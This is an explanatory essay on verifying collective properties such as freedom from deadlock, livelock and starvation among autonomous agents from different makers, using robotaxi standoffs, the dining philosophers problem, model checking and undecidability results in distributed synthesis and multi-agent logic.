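# Verifying Collective Properties of Autonomous Agents Built by Different Makers

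## What has to be guaranteed, and why separate makers make it hard

A collective property of autonomous agents is one that no single agent has alone, because it describes their joint behaviour. One example is that the agents never block one another permanently. Verifying such a property means showing that the group has it, either before the agents go into service or while they run. Computer scientists have worked on this since the 1970s for programs that share a processor or a database, where one team could usually read all the code. Robotaxis, drones and software agents now share streets, airspace and files with agents from other companies, which mostly do not show one another their code.

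In one example from October 2026, pedestrians on a street in Austin, Texas, filmed three driverless taxis facing one another: a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a Zoox, Amazon's box-shaped vehicle. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), a blog post that embeds the video, names the three vehicles but not the city. Most of the detail comes from *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), which a technology channel uploaded to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. In this account, the Waymo and the Zoox met head-on between two rows of parked cars, and the Cybercab got caught up with them. The Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab reversed to make room, came forward and reversed again without clearing the jam.

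This evidence is thin. Neither account reports how long the standoff lasted or how it ended, neither includes a statement from any of the companies, and the only source for the reversing Cybercab is the person who filmed it. 凤凰网 attributes the standoff to the three brands' software being unable to negotiate right of way. That is plausible, but a video filmed from the pavement cannot show what any of the three programs was computing. It shows little more than three cars making no visible progress on a narrow street during the recording.

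*Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a second Austin case, with photographs from Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab. Dowling said that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and ended up nose to nose with the Cybercab, while a second Waymo came up behind, so the Cybercab could not back out.

Agents from a single maker can also block one another. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco, two of them apparently touching, according to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* reports that the jam ended after a worker opened the door of one car, which then backed up by itself and let another drive away.

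So cars can get stuck even when they have the same maker. Separate makers change who could have predicted it. Waymo has the code of all three San Francisco cars and could, in principle, have worked out what they would do on that street, but nobody has the code of all three Austin cars.

### Agents and the system they form

An agent is a program or machine that observes part of its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Two cars on the same street receive different input if their sensors differ. Waymo and Zoox supplement their cameras with radar and laser sensing, while Tesla uses cameras alone, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported when the Cybercab launched. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes the Cybercab's eight cameras feeding a neural network that identifies objects, estimates their size and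 plans a path.

A private policy is one that the other makers, and often the verifier, cannot inspect. Makers may also withhold other information. According to the radio company Audacy, Tesla redacted the narrative details of its Austin crashes from public filings, so outsiders have little to help them reconstruct even one incident.

The joint state of a group is everything relevant about it at one moment: where each agent is, what it holds, what is in its memory, and the condition of the surroundings. Composition turns separate agents into one system. Each agent's policy picks an action, the actions together produce the next joint state, and the process repeats. The resulting sequence of joint states is a trace. A system usually has many possible traces because timing, sensor noise and passengers vary from run to run. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as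 a set of traces. A system has the property when every trace it can produce is in that set.

The standard miniature of all this is the dining philosophers. Five agents sit in a ring with one resource between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both of the resources beside it to do its work. The philosophers' resources are forks, but files, charging bays or stretches of road would do as well. Number the agents 0 to 4 and put resource 0 to the left of agent 0, resource 1 to the left of agent 1, and so on round, so that agent 2 needs resources 2 and 3, and agent 4 needs resources 4 and 0. All five run the same policy:

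1. Wait until the left resource is free, and take it.
2. Keep it, wait until the right resource is free, and take that too.
3. Work, put both back, and start again.

Each agent holds zero, one or two resources, so five digits, one per agent, describe the joint state. The ring starts at 00000. Five digits with three values each would allow 243 combinations, but two agents cannot hold the same resource, which leaves 82, all of them reachable. In all but one of these states, at least one agent can act.

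The exception is 11111. Every agent holds its left resource and waits for its right one, which is its neighbour's left one, so no agent can ever move again. If all five agents move at the same moment, each finds its left resource free and takes it, and the ring reaches this state in one step. If they move one at a time, it takes five steps.

No agent in the ring is faulty, and each one always finishes its work when its neighbours are idle. Suppose a second maker sells an agent that reaches for its right resource first. A ring of five of those can also deadlock, with each agent holding its right resource and waiting for its left. But a ring that mixes the two products cannot deadlock, because deadlock requires every agent to hold the resource on the same side. The same agent, running the same code, can therefore deadlock in one group but not in another.

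Deadlock is emergent in the sense that it is a property of the group that cannot be identified by examining any single member. The policies and the starting state together still completely determine whether it occurs. Mixing makers is not dangerous in itself, since the mixed ring in this example is the safe one. The problem is that someone who cannot see the policies does not know which ring they have.

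### Deadlock, livelock and starvation

A deadlock is a state in which every agent in a group waits for another in the group, so that none can proceed. Four classical conditions have to hold together for one to occur:

1. Exclusive use: only one agent at a time can hold a resource.
2. Hold and wait: an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
3. No forced release: nobody can take a resource away from the agent that holds it.
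4. Circular wait: there is a closed chain of agents in which each waits for something the next one holds.

The state 11111 meets all four conditions for deadlock. Designers can prevent deadlock by removing any one of them. For instance, they can remove the circular wait by numbering the resources and making every agent take the lower-numbered one first.

The conditions apply fairly naturally to cars on a street. Two cars cannot occupy the same stretch of road, each keeps its own stretch while it waits for the one ahead, and the wait becomes circular when each needs the stretch the other occupies. The Waymo behind Dowling's Cybercab prevented it from backing up, the one obvious way to give up its stretch voluntarily.

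Real streets meet the third condition least well, because people can step in. In a Waymo standoff that Axios covered, a police officer scanned a QR code on the car to reach the company's specialists, climbed in, had the automated driving disengaged and drove the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode took less than three minutes. The company's remote staff also send guidance when a car's system requests help. Any assessment of a robotaxi fleet should count these remedies, but they need a person for every jam and start to work only after the jam has formed.

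Livelock is a run in which agents keep acting but none makes progress. A small repair to the ring can cause it. If each agent puts its left resource back and tries again after waiting ten seconds for the right one, the ring cannot freeze, because no agent holds one resource forever while waiting for the other. But if all five agents run in step, they will pick up their left resources, wait, put them back, and start again, so the trace alternates between 00000 and 11111 forever.

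The Austin standoff, which 凤凰网 calls a deadlock, is better described as a livelock because, by its account, the Cybercab kept acting, reversing and returning while the Waymo crept forward. Caution can contribute to such standoffs. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* quotes Banafa, an AI expert, on the San Francisco jam. He thinks each vehicle acts independently to stay safe, and that too much caution in tight spots can lead to indecision.

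Starvation is a run in which one agent waits forever while others are served. Go back to the original policy and suppose that agent 2 holds resource 2 and waits for resource 3, which agent 3 is using. Agent 3 finishes, puts resource 3 back, and picks it up again before agent 2 reacts. If this repeats, the ring stays busy and never deadlocks, and agent 2 never works. Nor does agent 1, which is waiting for resource 2. Agent 3 need not be designed to hog anything. If its maker simply wrote faster software than agent 2's maker did, that is enough. (Milder inequality, where everybody is served but some much less often, calls for fairness measures and is a separate matter.)

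### Safety and liveness

How these failures can be ruled out depends on whether they violate safety (something bad never happens) or liveness (something good eventually happens). Leslie Lamport drew this distinction in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider later gave the now-standard definition of liveness.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. More exactly, every trace that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation could satisfy the property, so the finite part of the trace up to that point is enough to show the violation.

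A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. More exactly, every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the property, so no finite trace can refute it.

*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) uses an elevator as its example. The safety property is that the elevator arrives at a floor only if somebody called it there. The liveness property is that it eventually goes to every floor where somebody called it. An elevator that never moves satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property. Similarly, three robotaxis that never move would satisfy any rule against collisions without transporting any passengers.

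Most things people want from a machine combine safety and liveness. A taxi ride should reach the far end of the street (liveness) and hit nothing on the way (safety). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) illustrates the theorem with a system that should output 0 for a while and then 1 forever. The safety part is that no 0 ever follows a 1, and the liveness part is, roughly, that a 1 eventually appears.

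Avoiding collisions is plainly a safety property. A collision happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards undoes it.

Freedom from starvation and freedom from livelock are both liveness properties, so no finite observation can show that either has been violated. However long agent 2 has waited, it might get its turn next. In the San Francisco video a man asks, "Are they just going to stay there forever?" No video, however long, could show that they would, because they might leave after it ended.

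Alpern and Schneider list deadlock freedom among the safety properties, which is clearly right for the ring, where 11111 is a bad state and one checks whether the system can reach it. This works because the ring's joint state includes what each agent is waiting for, and because the known policy rules out giving up. Someone in the street watching two cars block each other has neither piece of information. A true deadlock looks exactly like a standoff in which one car will reverse in thirty seconds. When the policies are private, the part of the joint state that would identify a deadlock is hidden, so the onlooker can ask only whether the cars will eventually move, which is a liveness question and harder to settle by watching.

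Replacing "eventually" with a deadline is a practical way around some of this. The requirement that every taxi gets through within three minutes is a safety property, so timing a taxi can show that it has been violated. Most requirements on real fleets should probably take this form. But somebody has to choose the deadline, and meeting it depends on how fast the other agents move, whereas "eventually" required only that they move at all.

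### What a proof, a test and a monitor each establish

A proof covers every trace that a model of the system can produce, including those nobody has thought of. Alpern and Schneider point out that safety and liveness properties need different arguments. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every possible step, and rules out the bad event. "Each resource has at most one holder" is an invariant of the ring, which guarantees that two neighbours never work at the same time. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that keeps falling until the good event occurs and cannot fall forever, such as the number of agents ahead in a queue.

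Both arguments go through every agent's possible steps, so the verifier must know what those steps are. A private policy obstructs verification most directly by hiding them. A proof also holds only for its model. If the model assumes that a car has perfect brakes, the proof does not cover cars with imperfect brakes.

A test runs the real agents, or a simulation of them, for a limited time. It can expose a collision or a deadlock but cannot show that none will occur. It also cannot show that a liveness property fails, because the required event might have happened after the test stopped.

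The value of a clean test record depends on which timings the testers tried, as the ring shows. Suppose a tester picks at random, before each move, which of the five agents goes next. The ring freezes within five moves if the first five picks are all different, which has a probability of 5!/5⁵, or about 4 per cent. A few hundred short runs would almost certainly reveal the fault. Suppose instead that the agents in the laboratory start a second apart, and that each takes both resources, works and puts them back within its second. The deadlock will then never appear, however many runs the tester does. A maker that tests its agent against its own guess at a competitor's timing is in roughly this position, and the competitor's next software update can make even a good guess out of date.

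A runtime monitor observes a single trace, and only up to the present. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) sets out, with computer-checked proofs, what the monitor can conclude. It can report "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace so far satisfies the property, and "violated" if none does. Otherwise it can give no verdict.

A monitor checking "no two cars collide" can normally reach only the verdict "violated", and only once a crash happens. A monitor checking "this car eventually gets through" can report success as soon as the car is through. Amjad and colleagues show that a monitor can never reach a verdict on "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement". Whatever has happened so far, all requests from now on might be answered, or the last one might wait forever. Freedom from starvation has the same form, since the ring has to serve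 every hungry agent again and again. Monitoring alone can't settle it, but a deadline again helps, because a monitor can report a missed deadline.

A monitor has one large advantage for agents from separate makers, because it can work without access to their policies. It only has to observe the events that the property refers to.

### Three degrees of knowledge about a policy

How much anyone can guarantee depends heavily on what the verifier knows about each agent, and three cases cover most of the ground.

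If the policies are open, the verifier has every agent's decision rule and can compose the rules and search the joint states for a bad one, as with the 82 states of the ring. A company that runs a single fleet can do this for its own cars. But a company can have access to the policies without having checked every street, as the San Francisco jam showed, and a policy that is a large neural network can be very hard to analyse even when it is open.

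A maker may keep its agent's policy private but publish a promise about the agent's behaviour, of the form "if my surroundings behave like this, I will behave like that". Computer scientists call this an assume-guarantee contract. In the ring, a maker might promise that its agent puts both resources back within a minute of obtaining them. For a narrow street, it might promise that its car reverses to the nearest gap if the oncoming vehicle entered first. The verifier then reasons from the promises instead of the policies. Any conclusion holds only as long as every agent keeps its promise, so somebody with access to each agent's code, or at least to its behaviour, has to check that it does.

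Or the policy may be private with no promise at all. The verifier then has to allow for everything the agent can physically do. In the ring, that includes taking a resource and never putting it back, which would leave a neighbour waiting forever no matter how well the neighbour's maker had designed it.

Robotaxis fall between the last two cases. Traffic law is in effect a set of promises about lanes, lights and right of way that all the companies must keep. If the account in 凤凰网 is right, those promises did not determine which of the three cars should back up on a street too narrow for them to pass. According to the same account, human drivers settle this with eye contact and a wave.

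## What cannot be guaranteed when nothing is known about the other agents

If an agent's policy is private and comes with no promise about how the agent will behave, a single bad policy is enough to defeat most collective guarantees, and such a policy is usually easy to write down.

### One bad policy is enough

In the ring, the bad policy is "take the left resource and keep it". If agent 3 follows it, agent 2 can't keep getting its turn, whatever policy its maker writes.

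A vehicle also can't guarantee that it will avoid collisions. On an open plane, a pursuer that is faster than another vehicle and can turn as sharply as it likes can always hit it. If the pursuer always steers straight at the other vehicle, the gap closes at least as fast as the difference between their speeds, whichever way the other vehicle goes. A pursuer moving at 20 metres per second that starts 50 metres behind a car moving at 15 will hit it within ten seconds. Real cars can't turn as freely, so a nimble target might dodge for a while, but walls along real streets limit where it can go.

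*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), gives a more ordinary example. When a car on a highway has other cars on all sides, nothing it does can ensure that none of them hits it. It can't avoid such positions without, in the paper's words, "staying in the parking lot", because they arise on every highway with more than two lanes.

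Without any assumptions about the other agents, a maker can still guarantee some things about its own agent's actions. For example, it can guarantee that agent 2 puts both resources back within a minute of obtaining them, whatever policies the other agents follow. But this is not a collective property, and guaranteeing one requires either an assumption about the other agents or a device that constrains them.

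*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the RSS rules, explains that every vehicle must obey them and that the safety proof assumes the other vehicles do too. Assume-guarantee contracts generalize this arrangement.

A lock server that takes back any resource after a minute removes the deadlock condition "no forced release", whatever policy agent 3 runs. Shields also constrain an agent instead of relying on trust, by blocking its forbidden actions. Such constraints require somebody to control the resource. A file system can revoke a lock, but nobody can free a stretch of road blocked by a stationary car without towing the car away.

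Even a fairly weak assumption about the other agents can allow some guarantees. Suppose agents may crash, but a crashed agent stops acting. Pike and Sivilotti, in *Dining Philosophers with Crash Locality 1*, measure how far the harm spreads from the crashed agent. If the network has known time limits, so that neighbours can tell a dead agent from a slow one, the best algorithms confine the harm to the crashed agent. Without such limits, even the best algorithms let the harm reach agents up to two places away, which in a ring of five includes everyone. Nesterenko and Arora (2002), in *Dining philosophers that tolerate malicious crashes*, allow the failing agent to do anything for a finite time before it stops, and still limit how many others it affects. The misbehaviour must be finite because allowing it to continue forever would bring back the original problem.

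### Agents that work alone and fail together

Even if every maker builds an agent that works properly on its own, the agents can deadlock together. *Distributed controller synthesis for deadlock avoidance* (Gimbert, Mascle and colleagues, 2022) calls a policy locally live if an agent running it alone never gets stuck. The left-first policy in the ring is locally live, but five agents running it can still deadlock.

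A regulator that certified each agent separately, however thoroughly, would therefore approve all five, and the agents would still deadlock. The assumption has to cover how the agents interact.

Even if the makers all install the same published policy, their agents can still deadlock, as Lehmann and Rabin (1981) showed in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*. Their result assumes three conditions on the ring. First, there is no central memory or arbiter, so agents affect one another only through what neighbours share. Second, all agents run the same program and have no identification numbers. Third, all agents start in the same state as one another, and so do all the resources. Under these conditions, no deterministic policy is free of deadlock, which they define as a run where somebody is hungry and nobody ever eats again, so the term includes livelock.

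The proof uses an awkward but legal timing in which all five agents become hungry together and then, in each round, take one elementary action each, in order.

1. At the start of a round, all five agents are in the same state and all five resources look alike.
2. The policy is deterministic, so all five agents choose the same action. If the action involves a resource, it is on the same side for everyone, say the left.
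3. The five left resources are five different objects, so no agent's action changes what another agent finds in that round. All five get the same result.
4. At the end of the round the agents are again all in the same state, and the next round begins the way this one did.
5. If any agent ever obtained both its resources, all five would hold both at the end of that round. That would take ten resources, and there are only five.

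So none of the agents ever does any work. Lehmann and Rabin state the claim about rounds without the details, which steps 2 and 3 fill in. The argument applies to every deterministic policy, including those that back off and retry.

A solution becomes possible if any one of the three conditions is dropped. Numbering the resources breaks the symmetry, and so does a ring in which some agents take the left resource first and others take the right. Robotaxis already have number plates, so a tie-breaking rule based on them is conceivable, but all the makers would have to adopt it.

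### What a coin toss buys

Lehmann and Rabin's own solution keeps all three conditions and gives each agent a coin. A hungry agent does the following:

1. Toss the coin to choose left or right.
2. Wait until the resource on that side is free, and take it.
3. If the other resource is free, take it and work. If not, put the first one back and toss again.

Under the timing that defeated every deterministic policy, all five agents toss at the same time. They all pick the same side with probability 1/16. Otherwise, at least one agent gets both resources. The chance that ten rounds in a row fail is about one in a trillion.

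Lehmann and Rabin proved much more than this. Their result holds against a scheduler that decides who moves next, knows everything including past coin tosses, and tries to prevent anyone from eating. The scheduler cannot foresee future tosses, and it must keep giving every agent turns. The proof looks for two neighbours of whom the left one has drawn left and the right one has drawn right. The resource between them is then neither one's first choice. If both are still waiting for their first resource, whichever gets it sooner will find the shared one free and start to work. In a run where nobody ate, the coins would produce such a pair again and again, each time with at least an even chance that one of the two eats within two more tosses. So the probability that nobody ever eats is zero. (They describe the proof as "hopefully correct" and the last in a sequence of incorrect ones.)

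"Probability one" is slightly weaker than "always", because a run in which the coins agree forever is still possible, although it has probability zero. The guarantee also gives no deadline. *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for the probabilistic model checker PRISM, reports a time bound that Lynch, Saias and Segala later proved. If every hungry agent gets a step at least once per time unit, somebody eats within 13 units with a probability of at least 1/8. After 35 such periods, or 455 units, the chance that nobody has eaten is below 1 per cent. This bound is probably very pessimistic, since it allows for the worst scheduler.

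Individual agents can still starve, because some schedules keep all but one of them hungry forever with probability one. Lehmann and Rabin's "courteous" version prevents this by letting each agent see whether its neighbours are hungry and which of each pair ate last. If an agent ate more recently than a hungry neighbour, it does not take the resource they share as its first. Every hungry agent then eventually eats, with probability one.

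These guarantees also depend on assumptions about the agents. Every agent must run the algorithm, an agent that is using its two resources must finish and put both back, and an agent may die only while it is neither using nor seeking resources. The guarantees also depend on how agents and resources are connected. *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (Herescu and Palamidessi, 2001) shows that Lehmann and Rabin's algorithms fail when agents and resources can form arbitrary networks, and proposes a different algorithm based on random priorities.

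### Checking every number of agents at once

Even if all the policies are open, there are limits to what a verifier can compute. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops.

In 1986 Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds for a system with any number of agents. Such a proof would be useful because the number often changes. A street may have three taxis today and thirty next year, and the property would only have to be proved once. Apt discusses the 1986 paper in *Two three pages papers* (2012).

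In *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues describe a construction that most undecidability proofs in this field use. It starts from a two-counter machine, a program with a finite list of instructions and two counters that it can raise by one, lower by one and test for zero. Such machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it runs forever.

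The construction turns the machine into a group of very simple agents. One controller agent stores which instruction comes next, and n storage agents hold the counters. The number of agents in state A can represent the first counter, and the number in state B the second. To raise the first counter, the controller gets an idle agent to switch to A. To test it for zero, the controller checks whether any agent is in A, using a method that depends on how the agents communicate. A counter cannot exceed n within n steps, so n storage agents are enough to reproduce n steps of the machine.

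If the machine stops after 5,000 steps, the controller in a system with 5,000 storage agents reaches the instruction "stop". If the machine never stops, the controller never reaches that instruction, however many agents there are. So the property "the controller never reaches stop" holds for every number of agents exactly when the machine runs forever, and an algorithm that could determine whether the property holds for every number of agents could also determine whether the machine runs forever.

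A verifier can check systems of one agent, then two, then three, and will eventually find a fault if any size has one, because each size has finitely many joint states. But no method can always recognise when every size is free of faults, which a guarantee requires.

Verification remains undecidable when agents can join and leave during a run, as cars on a street do. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*. They again stored counters in agents, and treated an agent's departure as a counter decreasing without an instruction.

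### Designing agents that see different things

In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) studied how to design agents that satisfy a property, rather than how to check existing agents. Given the property and a plan of which agent receives which information, the designer must find a finite program for each agent so that together they maintain the property whatever their surroundings do, or establish that no such programs exist. Pnueli and Rosner proved that this problem is undecidable even with two agents, if each gets its own input from the surroundings and cannot see the other's.

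In *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, Finkbeiner and Schewe give a proof that resembles questioning two witnesses in separate rooms. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, they define a property that requires each agent to write out the machine's computation as a series of snapshots after it receives a start signal. A formula of fixed length cannot compare an arbitrarily long snapshot with the one before it, but it can compare two snapshots that the agents write at the same time. So the property also requires that if one agent's snapshot directly follows the other's in the computation, their next two snapshots are related in the same way.

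The surroundings send the two start signals separately, with any delay between them. Suppose one agent writes several snapshots correctly and gets the next one wrong. For some delay, the other agent is exactly one snapshot behind, and the comparison then reveals the error. The first agent cannot see the other's start signal, so it cannot rule out this delay, and its only safe policy is to write out the true computation. The property also requires both agents to reach the machine's halting state. Finite programs that meet these requirements exist exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for designing them would solve the halting problem.

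The theorem shows that no general tool can take any property and a list of each car's sensors and always return either working controllers or a correct answer that none exist. This holds even if the makers share everything about their designs, because the difficulty comes from what each agent cannot see while it runs. Controllers may still exist for a particular street, and engineers may be able to find them.

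### Restrictions that restore an answer

Both undecidability theorems show that no algorithm works for every system. But few streets or file stores can simulate a general-purpose computer, and algorithms do exist for large restricted classes of systems.

Whether Apt and Kozen's problem is decidable depends on how the agents communicate. According to Bloem and colleagues, it is decidable for agents in a ring that pass round a token carrying no information, where cutoffs reduce the check to rings of a few agents. If the token can carry a value, the problem is undecidable again. The problem is also decidable, for both safety and liveness, if agents interact only in pairs and any two can meet. A meeting of two agents cannot reveal that no agent is in state A, so the controller can no longer test for zero. If agents can broadcast to everyone, safety is still decidable but liveness is not.

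Timeouts can also make verification undecidable. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026) notes that whether some number of agents can reach a bad state is decidable if each agent has one clock, but undecidable if each has two.

*On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (Delpy, Muscholl and Sutre, 2026) studies agents that communicate only with their parent and children in a tree. Safety is undecidable in general for these systems. It becomes decidable if the tree has a maximum depth, although deciding it takes a prohibitive amount of computation. It also becomes decidable if each agent can switch only a limited number of times between dealing with its parent and dealing with its children. The paper's example is a web scraper in which each agent receives an address from its parent, exchanges addresses and results with its children, and reports back to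 its parent, so each agent goes through three phases regardless of the tree's depth.

Finkbeiner and Schewe showed that Pnueli and Rosner's problem is undecidable exactly when the plan contains an "information fork", meaning that two agents still to be designed each receive information from the surroundings that the other cannot fully deduce. Forwarding everything one of the two agents receives to the other removes the fork between them. Fixing one agent's program and giving it to the designer also works, so if one of two robotaxi makers published a finite policy and stuck to it, the other would face a decidable problem. The general algorithm for fork-free cases is still extremely slow, because each additional agent to be designed can add another exponential to its running time.

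Gimbert and colleagues studied when an algorithm can find policies that avoid deadlock if each agent knows only its own past actions. The problem is undecidable with three agents and four locks (resources that only one agent at a time can hold). It is decidable if no agent uses more than two locks, however many agents there are, or if every agent releases its locks in the reverse of the order in which it took them. The dining philosophers use two locks each and meet further conditions that make the problem solvable in polynomial time.

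The table sets the main assumptions against what they make possible.

| Assumption or device | Obtainable guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the other agents | Only properties of one's own agent's actions |
| A lock server takes resources back after a deadline | No agent keeps a resource forever, though some may still starve |
| Each agent works properly when alone | No deadlock guarantee for the group |
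| A ring of identical deterministic agents with a symmetric start and no central help | No policy can guarantee freedom from deadlock |
| The same ring with coin tosses, where agents return resources and keep getting turns | Somebody hungry eats, with probability one; in the courteous version, everybody does |
| Known finite policies, any number of agents, meetings only in pairs between any two | An algorithm decides whether a safety or liveness property holds for every number |
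| Agents still to be designed, with no information fork | An algorithm finds suitable policies or establishes that none exist |
| At most two locks per agent | An algorithm decides whether deadlock-free policies exist |

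## Model checking when the policies are known

Suppose every maker gives the verifier its agent's policy, the group is fixed, and each agent has finitely many states. The verifier can then, in principle, determine whether deadlock, livelock or starvation can occur by model checking, an automatic search of all reachable states of a model. The undecidability results above do not apply, because they concern groups of every size at once, or agents that nobody has designed yet. In practice, the number of states limits what the verifier can check.

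### From separate agents to one model

The verifier describes each agent by its local states, its actions and two functions. The protocol function lists the actions available in each local state. The transition function gives the next local state based on the current one, the agent's own action and the other agents' actions. The verifier models anything that belongs to no agent, such as a traffic light, in an extra component called the environment.

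A left-first agent in the ring has three local states, 0, 1 and 2, which are the number of resources it holds. In state 0, its protocol function lets it stay idle or take the left resource. In state 1, it can only wait for the right resource and take it, and in state 2 it works and puts both back. When the function allows several actions, the search tries each one, so verification doesn't require knowing when an idle agent will start trying to take resources.

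The global model is the product of these parts. Each state is a joint state of the group, and in each transition every agent takes an action that its protocol function allows.

The checker starts from 00000 and keeps a list of the states it has found. If the agents move one at a time, the first step leads to 5 new states, the second to 15 more, and the next three to 25, 25 and 11. After that, every move leads to a state already on the list, so there are 82 in all. One of the last 11 is 11111, where no agent can move. Because the checker recorded which state led to each new one, it can work backward from 11111 and print a counterexample, a trace that leads to the violation: 00000, 10000, 11000, 11100, 11110, 11111.

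An engineer who reads this trace might number the resources and make agent 4 take resource 0 before resource 4. The same search then finds 70 reachable states, and some agent can move in each. This proves that a ring of these five agents never deadlocks.

### Why the product explodes

Both searches are tiny, but each additional agent multiplies the number of states, by about 2.4 in the left-first ring. *Philosophers* (Hillah, 2024) gives counts for a ring whose agents may take the resource on either side first. Each resource is then free, held by one neighbour or held by the other, so a ring of n agents has 3ⁿ reachable states. The total grows faster when each agent has more local states. In PRISM's model of Lehmann and Rabin's coin-tossing agents, each agent has 12 local states to keep track of its tosses and retries.

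| Agents in the ring | Left side first (3 local states) | Either side first (4 local states) | Coin toss (12 local states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82 | 243 | 93,068 |
| 10 | 6,726 | 59,049 | 8.7 billion |
| 20 | 45 million | 3.5 billion | 7.5 × 10¹⁹ |

A program that examined a million states per second would need about two and a half hours to check the ten coin-tossing agents and more than two million years to check twenty.

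Symbolic model checkers store a whole set of states as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions that merges identical parts, and compute all successors of the set in one operation instead of listing states one by one. If a system is regular, the diagram can stay small even when the set is enormous. PRISM built the model of 30 coin-tossing agents, with about 6 × 10²⁹ states, in about 45 minutes, then confirmed in about five seconds that whenever somebody is hungry, somebody eventually eats. For the ring that Hillah describes, one tool in the Model Checking Contest, a competition between model checkers, counted the states for 2,000 agents and got a number with 955 digits.

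These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because decision diagrams are very well suited to a ring of identical agents that interact only with their neighbours. Agents from separate makers on an irregular street network would probably produce much larger diagrams.

### Writing down the property

The checker also needs the property as a formula. In computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic, A means "on every run from here" and E means "on at least one run from here". G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". Three formulas show how much depends on the combination:

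- AG ¬stuck: the system never reaches a state where nobody can move.
- AG EF work₂: whatever has happened so far, there is still some way for agent 2 to get to work.
- AG AF work₂: on every run, agent 2 works again and again.

The left-first ring violates all three because of 11111. The numbered ring satisfies the first two but violates the third, since agent 2 can still starve. So a maker's proof that there is no deadlock may not rule out starvation.

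It is easy to specify a property that the system should not have. *The Dining Philosophers Problem* (Kfoury, 2018) includes the CTL formula AG ¬(e₁ ∧ e₄) among its examples, which means that philosophers 1 and 4 never eat at the same time. But in a ring numbered from 1 to 5, these two are not neighbours and share no fork. A checker would refute the formula with a four-step counterexample in which each of them picks up two forks.

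### What a coalition can ensure

CTL can't distinguish whether agent 2 starves because its own policy is bad or because the other agents leave it no chance. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can make this distinction because it replaces CTL's path quantifiers A and E with an operator for teams. In *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, Dima and Ţiplea (2011) explain that ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means the team A has a collective strategy to enforce φ. The strategy has to work whatever the agents outside the team do.

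Suppose each agent in the ring may take any free resource beside it, keep it, or put it back. Then ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F work₂ is false, because agent 3 can take resource 3 and keep it. But ⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩F work₂ is true, whatever agents 0 and 4 do. Agents 1 and 3 can put back the resources they share with agent 2 and not take them again, and agent 2 can take both when its turn comes. Agent 2's maker therefore needs an agreement with only two neighbours.

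A checker finds such answers by working backwards. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F work₂, it starts with the states in which agent 2 is working. It then adds each state where the team has a joint action that leads into this set whatever the outsiders choose, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. If the final set contains the starting state, the formula is true, and the joint actions found in these steps form the team's strategy.

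This approach suits agents from different makers better than CTL does. For agents outside the team, the verifier needs only a list of what they can physically do, so their policies can stay private. The verifier doesn't need finished policies for the team either, because the checker searches for those policies itself.

ATL's answers have two limits. A property counts as true only if the team can guarantee it whatever the other agents do, so many useful properties come out false because of obstruction that no real competitor would attempt. A true formula also shows only that a joint strategy exists. If the team's agents come from three companies, someone still has to persuade all three to adopt it.

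### When agents cannot see everything

The backward computation assumes that the team sees the whole joint state, but real cars can't read one another's memory. With imperfect information, a strategy has to choose the same action whenever two situations look the same to the agent. Dima and Ţiplea proved that checking ATL then becomes undecidable if agents can also remember everything they have observed. (Researchers had repeated this result for years on the strength of unpublished work by Yannakakis, but nobody had published a proof.)

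In the construction, agents 1 and 2 try to keep the system in states labelled "ok", while agent 3 only decides which way the run branches. The possible runs, laid side by side, encode the tape of a Turing machine. Some neighbouring runs look identical to agent 1 and others to agent 2. Each agent must act the same way in runs it cannot tell apart, and this passes information about the machine's moves along the tape. Agents 1 and 2 can keep the system in "ok" states forever exactly when the machine never halts. The construction needs only three agents and one short formula, so limiting the problem to small groups does not make it decidable.

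The problem becomes decidable again under some restrictions. "Decidability results for ATL*, with imperfect information and perfect recall" (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows this for hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. Rival robotaxis can't be ranked this way, because each car's sensors pick up things the others miss. They could be if each car forwarded its sensor data up a chain, but competitors may not want to do that.

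The other common restriction is to consider only memoryless strategies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. If a memoryless strategy achieves the goal, agents with memory can achieve it too, since they can ignore what they remember. But if no memoryless strategy works, one that uses earlier observations still might.

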